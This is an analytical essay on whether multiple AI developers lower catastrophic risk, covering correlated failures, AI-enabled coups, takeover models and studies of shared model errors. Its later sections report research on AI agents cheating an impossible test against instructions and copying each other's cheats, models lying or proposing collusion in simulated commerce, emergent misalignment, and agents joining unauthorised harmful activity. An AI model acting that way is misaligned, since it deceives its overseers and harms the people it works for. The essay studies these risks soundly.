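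Gleave thinks many customers would accept a slightly less capable model if it did not lie about finishing a task, but they cannot easily see how models compare. Better public comparisons might therefore make honesty profitable. They would help less with problems that customers never notice, such as a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so.

The number of developers also affects how much a shared solution would help. The next table uses the earlier example, in which p has a 10% chance of being 91% and is otherwise 1%. It compares solving the shared problem, so that p is always 1%, with removing the developers' individual mistakes, so that p is zero whenever alignment is easy.

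| Developers | Neither solved | Shared problem solved | Individual mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 67% | 63% | 10% |

With one developer, nearly all the risk comes from the shared problem. With ten, solving the shared problem and preventing individual developers' mistakes are about equally useful. With a hundred, solving the shared problem alone barely helps, because so many developers can still make mistakes of their own. A method that solved the shared problem would make everyone safe only if it was also hard to misuse or apply carelessly.

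RLHF may stop working at about the same level of capability for every developer that depends on it, because humans cannot reliably rate work that they do not understand.

### When nobody is left to help

If developers tend to fail together, the chance that at least one fails is lower, but the chance that they all fail is much higher. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, and 10% if they all fail together or not at all. Dung and Mai use the same figures for a single system with ten safety techniques, where a catastrophe requires all ten to fail.

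If the developers whose systems are still safe can contain the others' failures, P may be the wrong measure of the risk. The table shows the probability that at least a given number out of ten developers fail, again with a mean p of 10%.

| At least this many fail | Independent failures | p is 91% or 1% | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% | 10% |
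| 6 | 0.01% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 4% | 10% |

If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, shared failure is much safer than independent failure. But if the remaining developers could contain one or two failures, so that a catastrophe required three, independent failure would be slightly safer. If a catastrophe required six failures, independent failure would be safer by a factor of several hundred.

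The view that developers fail together affects whether they should use different methods. Suppose two methods each have an independent 10% chance of a fatal flaw, and a flaw affects every developer who relies only on that method.

| How ten developers use the two methods | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| All use the same method | 10% | 10% |
| Five use each method | 19% | 1% |
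| All use both, and either is enough for safety | 1% | 1% |

Dividing the methods among the developers nearly doubles the chance that somebody fails but makes it ten times less likely that everybody does. The division is worthwhile only if the safe half of the developers could contain the other half's failures. Using both methods in every system is better on both counts, and Dung and Mai recommend research on techniques that fail under different conditions partly for this reason. However, the two methods would have to work together, and every developer would have to be willing to pay for both.

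## The view that several developers are safer than one

Some writers think that cutting the number of developers to one would be dangerous in itself, because if that developer's system failed, no other developer with a safe system could contain the failure. A sole developer would also have no competitor to find faults in its system, offer a different design if the first proved flawed, or stop its leaders from using general AI to take power.

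In terms of the simplest model, this view holds that p can fall as n rises and that one failure may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Both points are strongest as arguments against a monopoly and give much less reason to prefer a hundred developers to five.

### How rivals can make each other safer

One proposal for ending the race between AI companies is to merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into a single project with close ties to the US government. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, compares this proposal with keeping several projects.

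Forethought argues that competition can improve safety as well as erode it. Companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have reason to build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice.

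Suppose that a developer's own tests find 30% of the serious flaws in its system, and that each rival who examines the system independently also finds 30%. The developer alone would miss 70% of the flaws, but if four rivals also examined the system, only about 17% would go undetected. If the rivals all ran the same tests as the developer, however, they would find nothing new. Rivals also need access to the system, and companies rarely give competitors access before release. By then it may be too late if the system can escape human control. Auditors who build no AI could do the same work, though they would need comparable expertise.

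A sole developer would also be a single point of failure, because a flaw in its system would affect every copy and nobody would have a differently built system to use instead. Having several developers helps only if their designs differ, and the designs may be similar because developers have a commercial incentive to copy a training recipe that works.

Variety does not require everyone to have access to general AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favours a diverse network of systems and institutions, includes an intermediate scenario in which a few governments each run a national project. It also concedes that wide access has its own risks, such as the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology.

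The effect of a merger on theft is harder to judge. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on security, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract earlier and more determined attacks. Forethought also doubts that a merger would end racing. American companies would stop competing with one another, and their pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down later. However, China might respond by pooling its own resources, and a project created to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

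### The danger of a sole developer

The main objection to a single project is that its leaders could become too powerful. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

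At present, as *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators depend on other people. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and these people can refuse to take part. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle. The report identifies three ways in which that could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.

- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people then use and trust.

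- A few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking.

Secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best systems are both harder to maintain when there are other developers. Those developers have the expertise to detect a secret loyalty, and competition, which a monopoly wouldn't face, pushes each company to sell its best systems instead of keeping them to itself. Forethought adds that a single project would probably work more closely with the government than each of several projects would, so the project and the government would be less able to restrain each other.

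Having several developers would solve only part of the problem. Davidson and colleagues treat the concentration of power among AI projects and the concentration of power within a project as separate risks. A company with nine strong competitors could still let its chief executive alone direct its most capable systems. Many of the remedies, including rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and stronger oversight, work with any number of developers. However, Davidson and colleagues' proposal that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers requires several developers.

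A single project could have safeguards too. For example, it might only train and test the basic models, and leave private companies to adapt them and sell access. Forethought thinks such safeguards would be less reliable than competition, because a project that had already become very powerful could ignore them. Another option is to divide control of one project among several countries, so that no government could direct it alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft of a treaty to do this. In a Forethought interview, Hadshar discusses voting rules for such a project and a version, modelled on the international satellite organisation Intelsat, that would treat general AI as commercial infrastructure.

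Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but calls this a very uncertain best guess. The conclusion depends partly on Forethought's view that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is 90% would care much more about a merger's effect on misalignment than about who ends up in control. Forethought also expects how well either arrangement is run to matter more than which one is chosen.

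The definition of catastrophe determines whether the aggregate risk includes seizures of power. A permanent world dictatorship could count under the broad definition in *Against racing to AGI*, but not if only human extinction counts.

### The Polarity Problem

The arguments so far concern people who control AI. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what happens if AI systems act for themselves and seek power. They tentatively conclude that multipolar outcomes, in which several superintelligences shape the future, are safer for humanity than unipolar outcomes, in which only one does.

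Some proponents of this view imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about 10% of them will be aligned and can advocate for humanity. Even without many such advocates, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

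How much this helps depends on how many aligned systems humanity needs, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a critical mass. Suppose that each system independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, and that people survive if at least 5% of the systems are aligned. The probability of survival would then be 88% with 20 systems and 98% with 100. If survival required 25% of the systems to be aligned, the probability would be only 4% with 20 systems and below 0.01% with 100, so a single system would be safer, with its 10% chance. A larger population makes the share of aligned systems more predictable, which helps only if that share is large enough. And if one flaw affected every system, there might be no aligned systems.

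The paper's main reservation is that a long war between superintelligent systems could destroy humanity as a bystander, even if many of the systems were aligned. The paper accepts that if such a war is likely enough, one gamble on a single system could be safer.

Most of their paper is about which outcome to expect. In their basic model, a first system tries to disable a second one permanently before it can protect itself. Three lengths of time decide the result:

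- Attack time (AT) is how long the first system needs to plan and carry out its attack.

- Defence time (DT) is how long the second system needs to prepare its defence.

- Lag time (LT) is how far the second system's development is behind the first's.

The first system is ready to attack after AT, and the second is ready to defend itself after LT + DT. The outcome is therefore unipolar if

AT < LT + DT

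The time each system takes to become powerful does not matter, because in the model it is the same for both and cancels out.

In one example, the lag is probably months, attack and defence take days, and the probability of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%. In another, the lag averages 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days and a defence about three, and the probability is 0.3%.

More developers should shorten the lag, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note. Suppose that an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes ten, so that the second system survives if it is less than 20 days behind. If n developers each reach the necessary level at a random time within the same 300 days, the probability of this is

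1 − (1 − 20/300)^n

That gives 13% for two developers, 50% for ten and 87% for 30. But if a defence took longer than an attack, the first system would win no matter how many developers there were.

The paper provisionally suggests that a defence may well take longer than an attack, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. If a network has 100 equally obvious weaknesses and each side has time to find one, the defender has only a 1% chance of finding and repairing the one that the attacker uses. The advantage may pass to the defender when both sides can search more thoroughly, because a defender that repairs nearly everything leaves little to attack. The paper also suggests that the lag may well be longer than the attack time. So although it favours a multipolar outcome, it does not predict one by default.

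The model makes strong assumptions. In the basic version, there are only two systems, both know which is ahead and act as soon as they can, and conflict between them is unavoidable. If the systems could bargain, several might survive even where the model predicts one winner. *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether a small lead would be enough for domination. A leader might need to be many steps ahead, and its competitors could steal its model, learn from its outputs or sabotage its data centres before it gained that lead. Sabotage might preserve a balance of power, but it could also start a war.

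Measures that keep developers close in capability may also have drawbacks. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would shorten the competitors' lag, but it would also give more people access to powerful models, and close competitors may have more reason to give up safety for speed.

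### Exchanging one risk for another

The risk of misuse can rise as the risk of misalignment falls, even when the number of developers stays the same, because a person who wants to use general AI to take power needs a system that does what its owner wants. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the two risks "may even be anti-correlated", since learning that a takeover by misaligned AI is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely.

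Suppose that a misaligned system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that an aligned one has a 20% chance of doing so because its owner misuses it. If alignment succeeds half the time, misalignment contributes 25 percentage points and misuse ten, for a total risk of 35%. If alignment succeeds 90% of the time, misalignment contributes five points and misuse 18, for a total of 23%. In this example, better alignment reduces the risk from misalignment by 20 points but the total risk by only 12.

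Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. They think some techniques could in principle reduce the risk of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse, and they consider good governance especially important.

The two risks can also rise together. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it with power and would have few people to supervise it. A system with its own goals could then take control.

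Reducing the number of developers involves a similar exchange. It leaves fewer developers who could deploy a misaligned system, but also fewer who could stop one of the others from seizing power. The next example combines the two effects. Each developer has an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. The risk that someone seizes power is 20% with one developer and 20%/n with n developers. If the two kinds of catastrophe are independent, the total risk is

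1 − 0.98^n × (1 − 0.2/n)

| Developers | Risk from misalignment | Risk of seized power | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 10% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 1.0% | 33.9% |

The total risk is lowest with three developers. Each new developer adds just under two percentage points to the risk from misalignment. The second developer lowers the risk of seized power by ten points and the third lowers it by 3.3, but the fourth lowers it by only 1.7, which is less than the misalignment risk it adds.

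When the risks are small, the safest number of developers is close to √(s/p), where s is the risk that a sole developer seizes power and p is each developer's risk from misalignment. If s is 20%, the safest number is 14 when p is 0.1% and one when p is 20%. People who agree that power is dangerous in the hands of one developer can still disagree about how many developers there should be, because they disagree about p. If misalignment affected either every developer or none, the risk from misalignment would stay at 2% however many developers there were, and each new developer would make the world safer.

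The example also assumes that rivals are very good at stopping each other. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe, if several people have access to general AI, any one of them could try to subjugate everyone else. Suppose that each of n developers has a 20% chance of trying, and that each attempt succeeds with probability 1/n. More developers would mean more attempts, so the risk that one of them seizes power would fall only from 20% with one developer to 18% with ten. The total risk would be 21.6% with one developer and 22.2% with two, so a monopoly would be safest. For the risk to fall as it does in the table, each attempt's chance of success would have to be roughly 1/n².

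*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is pessimistic about many people owning general AI, but its author concluded after discussion that humanity could probably survive a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments.

### The dispute over nuclear proliferation

Scholars of nuclear weapons have had a similar argument for decades. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, describes its two sides. Optimists, led by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, hold that nuclear war would be so obviously ruinous that any leader will avoid it. In their view, a state needs only a few weapons that could survive an attack, and these are easy to hide or move. They conclude that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons could make even conventional war between major powers less likely. Pessimists agree that no state wants a nuclear war, but think one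 could start anyway.

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) presented one of the optimists' formal models in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*. They assumed that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. In their model, as more states acquire the weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

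The reason is that if k out of N states have nuclear weapons, only one side is armed in k × (N − k) pairs of states. With ten states, there are nine such pairs when one state is armed, 25 when five are, nine again when nine are, and none when all ten are. The number is highest when half the states are armed. If all 193 members of the United Nations were equally likely to fight one another, each new nuclear power after the present nine would increase the number of unequal pairs until about 96 states had the weapons. The model therefore gives little support to small increases in the number of nuclear states in general. The case is stronger for arming particular states, such as the main rival of a state that already has the bomb.

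General AI might follow the same curve if its owners could deter one another. The danger would then be greatest while only some had it, and could grow for a long time before it fell.

The formal debate also included *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981) and a 1985 reply from Berkowitz. In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) later urged caution about such modeling. They pointed out that a model must predict whether each state becomes more or less likely to start a war as the number of nuclear powers grows, and also by how much. Most models in economics and political science cannot predict the size of the change.

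Suppose that five states each have an independent 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, so the chance that at least one of them does is 4.9%. A sixth state then acquires nuclear weapons, which makes every state more cautious. If each state's risk falls to 0.9%, the total risk rises to 5.3%, but if it falls to 0.8%, the total drops to 4.7%. Whether rival AI developers lower the total risk by restraining one another likewise depends on how much restraint each new rival adds, which nobody has measured.

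Brito and Intriligator also thought that an accident or other inadvertent act was probably the main way proliferation could lead to nuclear war. Scott Sagan, Waltz's best-known critic, similarly argued that nuclear weapons are in the hands of "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations", as quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, and that such organisations are likely to make serious mistakes. Even if every state had nuclear weapons and perfect deterrence made deliberate nuclear war impossible, each arsenal would still add its own chance of an accident, as each developer does in the simplest model.

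The Cold War gives some idea of how large this remaining risk might be. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that there had been a 14.3% chance of nuclear war from international crises and a 34.9% chance from mishaps that one side might have mistaken for an attack. The estimates combine the historical record with many personal judgements, and one incident strongly affects them. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an apparent attack by five American missiles as a false alarm, without hard evidence that it was one. Without this incident, the estimated risk from mishaps falls to 14.6%, about the same as the risk from crises, so deterrence would still have failed to reduce about half of the danger.

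The gap may be wider for general AI. Deterrence works by threatening someone who is deciding whether to attack. It could discourage a developer from trying to seize power, but a developer that deploys a misaligned system by mistake is not choosing to attack, and a threat of retaliation would not show it that the system is unsafe. The system itself might respond to threats, but only if it had something to lose and its rivals could still strike back after its first move. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a system that attacks in time leaves its rival permanently unable to strike back.

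AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better military intelligence might reveal the positions of submarines and missiles that are now safe from attack because an enemy cannot find them. A state that feared losing its weapons this way would have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously and have less time to check them, so another false alarm like the one in 1983 would be more dangerous.

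## Whether failures at different developers are independent

The case for having several developers depends on their failures being at least partly independent, and the simplest formula treats them as fully independent. Nobody can test independence directly, because no developer has yet caused a catastrophe with general AI. The closest evidence comes from programs written by different people for the same task and from language models built by different companies.

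### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee explained why separately written programs might fail together, but they had no measurements. Knight and Leveson soon provided some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

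Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

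Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The programmers also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest.

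Combining the programs still helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while three programs deciding by majority vote failed on about 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of combining several versions of a program, rejected the finding, as did three of his former students. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They thought a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote a program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was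 identical.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. None of the UCLA experiments it reviews had tested independence. Knight and Leveson's programs were at least as reliable as those from the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. John Kelly, one of the critics, was later on the team for a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's. That experiment tested independence and also rejected it.

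Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent in the program they had studied. Their critics may be right that a better process would reduce the number of common faults, but the critics had no experiment showing that it would make failures independent.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model to write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

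Agents from different companies also wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. OpenAI's Codex was the only agent system whose accepted programs never failed. Voting helped here too, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three.

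Ron and colleagues studied one task and made one attempt with each combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 tasks with twelve models. For each pair of programs, it compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected from each program's own failures. On average, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. The figure rose to 72% for extreme inputs, such as the largest that a task allowed.

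A majority vote among five programs written by different models achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all five, the vote achieved only 24%. Different models therefore fail more independently than copies of one model, but their failures are still far from independent.

### Whether language models give the same wrong answers

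*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

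After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, but only by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. Sharing a developer therefore doesn't explain most of the agreement between models.

Models with nothing in common could still agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. This hardly matters for independence, because their failures would be correlated whatever the reason for the agreement.

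Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent information a group of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if they had erred independently. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, the effective number of independent votes among k models is

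k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models whose errors have a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. However, the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people didn't share.

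Studies of other tasks point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports how 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme items, and models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

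- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions. This probably overstates how alike the models are. Two excellent forecasters who both gave an event a 70% chance would also be wrong by the same amount, whatever happened.

Counting companies is therefore a poor way to measure variety. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead measured how well a computer could compress two models' answers together, since texts with a similar structure compress better as a pair. Across 38 models, pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. The link was modest but held on all ten sets of test questions. Groups of five models chosen for their variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers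 by majority vote than equally capable groups.

### Whether more capable models are more alike

Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

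Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how likely each model was to choose each answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

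Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming. Their strongest models had the most distinctive failures, while the weaker ones tended to fail the same tests. The type of task may explain the difference. Weak models guessing on a multiple-choice question may pick different wrong answers, while stronger ones may settle on the same tempting one. In programming, weak models may all miss the same obvious special cases. So it is too early to assume that general AI systems will be more alike than today's models.

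Even if the trend is real, shared errors are not necessarily becoming more frequent. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert advice, assumes that progress removes each model's own errors faster than it removes shared ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a model's answers are wrong for reasons of its own and another 10% for reasons shared by all models, and that these rates later fall to 1% and 5%. Shared errors would then make up five-sixths of all errors, up from half, even though they had become half as frequent.

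### Misbehaviour in the same situations

*AM-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing misalignment than exam questions do. It puts ten models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI through the same 35 scenarios, 25 times each. Some versions of a scenario give the model a threat to respond to, an opportunity to misbehave, or both. Misbehaviour was usually most common when both were present, and it was close to zero in every company's models when neither was. So the same circumstances tend to bring out misbehaviour in different companies' models, though not equally often.

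In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), models ran simulated businesses and sometimes sent emails that lied to other businesses or proposed collusion. The average rate of such emails had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between developers, compared with 10 points between model versions from the same developer. If versions vary that much, the average of five versions would vary by about 4.5 points by chance alone, so the developer may have made no difference. But independence depends on whether the models misbehave on the same occasions, and similar average rates do not show that they do.

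There is also evidence that the same flawed training can affect models differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes training twelve open models on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated ways. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly misaligned in both runs, while several others changed in only one. Developers who use the same bad method may therefore not all get the same result, at least with present models.

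### When one system copies another

Failures can also be linked without a common flaw if one failure causes the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete.

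One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, where agents could read each other's earlier work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating, and no agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

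The behavior of these agents is only indirect evidence about separate developers. Most of the experiments used copies of a single model, so the networks resemble one company's fleet of agents more than an industry. The agents also read each other's work between rounds, whereas rival developers keep much of theirs secret. Copying a cheat on a programming problem is also very different from causing a catastrophe. A company might start cutting corners after seeing a rival get away with it, but people would make that decision, and Vaid did not study people.

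The experiments are more informative about what could happen after deployment, when different developers' agents may work in the same places. According to Tieman and Markou, in the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of agents coordinated on unauthorised harmful activity and few refused.

Mixing models from different developers might break such a chain. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheat, so which developer's agents resist cheating may depend on the model version and the task.

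### Why separate developers fail alike

The studies suggest several common causes, some with better evidence than others:

- Developers train on much of the same data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists this first among its likely explanations, since all the major models learn from large parts of the public internet.

- Many systems have similar architectures. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a shared base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about eight percentage points. A different architecture may not be enough to make a model fail differently, however. Goel and colleagues saw little sign that Mamba, an alternative to the usual design, would do so.

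- Developers use similar training methods. The rise in similarity with capability was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that this later stage of training makes models more alike.

- Some models learn from the output of others. *Three Ceilings* cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that links different model families through distillation, as well as through common data and alignment methods. Kim and colleagues found one Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no public connection between the two.

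- Staff move between companies and take their habits and assumptions with them. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

- Some problems are hard for everyone. The students in Virginia and California had different teachers and no contact, but they still made the same mistakes. In one case, a programmer with more than ten years' professional experience had written a program that failed on the same inputs as one by a student with none.

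Developers could address most of these causes, for example by choosing different data or methods, but they can do much less about the last, which for general AI would include the unknown difficulty of alignment.

### From shared errors to shared catastrophes

The studies measure frequent, harmless errors, while the aggregate risk depends on rare and disastrous ones. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Suppose two programs each fail once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in a trillion runs, and nobody could run them often enough to check. The same limit applies to proving that rare failures are strongly linked.

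If developers rely on AI to check AI, errors that their models share could lead to catastrophes at more than one developer. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. If every developer's checking system has the same blind spot, dangerous systems could pass inspection at all of them.

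Nobody knows how strongly catastrophic failures would be correlated, but measured errors can show roughly how much the correlation matters. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% risk, and that their failures are as correlated as the errors of Kohli's nine models (about 0.39). Under the beta distribution used earlier for a shared risk, the chance that at least one fails would be 31%, compared with 65% if failures were independent. With a correlation of only 0.1, it would be 52%. The chance that all ten fail would be about 0.6% at the higher correlation, compared with one in ten billion under independence. These figures are only illustrations, because errors on a language test may be a poor guide to how developers lose control of general AI.

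The correlation for catastrophes could well be lower, because many possible failures have little to do with how a developer's model works. One company may rush a release to meet a deadline, another may have its model stolen because an employee was careless, and a third may have a chief executive who ignores the safety team. Such failures depend on particular people and events, so learning of one would change the estimated risk at other developers much less than discovering a flaw in a common training method would. Companies also score unevenly on safety practices, which suggests that these risks differ between developers.

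Even these causes are not fully independent. Competition can make several companies hurry at the same time, and a group of hackers who find a flaw in widely used software could steal from more than one of them.

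## Whether competing developers restrain themselves

Competition can make developers hurry, but each also has a reason to hold back, because a catastrophe would ruin the winner of a race along with the losers. Whether the per-developer risk, p, rises as more developers join depends largely on which incentive is stronger. In most of the race models described earlier, developers choose their precautions only once. In 2026 economists built a numerical model of the race in which companies observe and respond to each other month by month. In two experiments, people and language models played the companies.

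### A race with numbers attached

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its systems more capable, and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a company chooses only how much of the rest to devote to capability.

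The hazard, or rate of catastrophe per month, is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a system of the current capability, and k × speed is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Both h and k grow with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

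Slowing down therefore lets companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for more months. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. V is positive in the baseline, so delay reduces total hazard in that case.

A catastrophe would destroy the value of every company. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its basic value and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival to the prize by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a company one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level.

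Suppose N equally fast companies each produce one Nth of the industry's hazard, and one of them could arrive one month sooner.

- The cost is V/N, because the company speeds up only its own share of the hazard.

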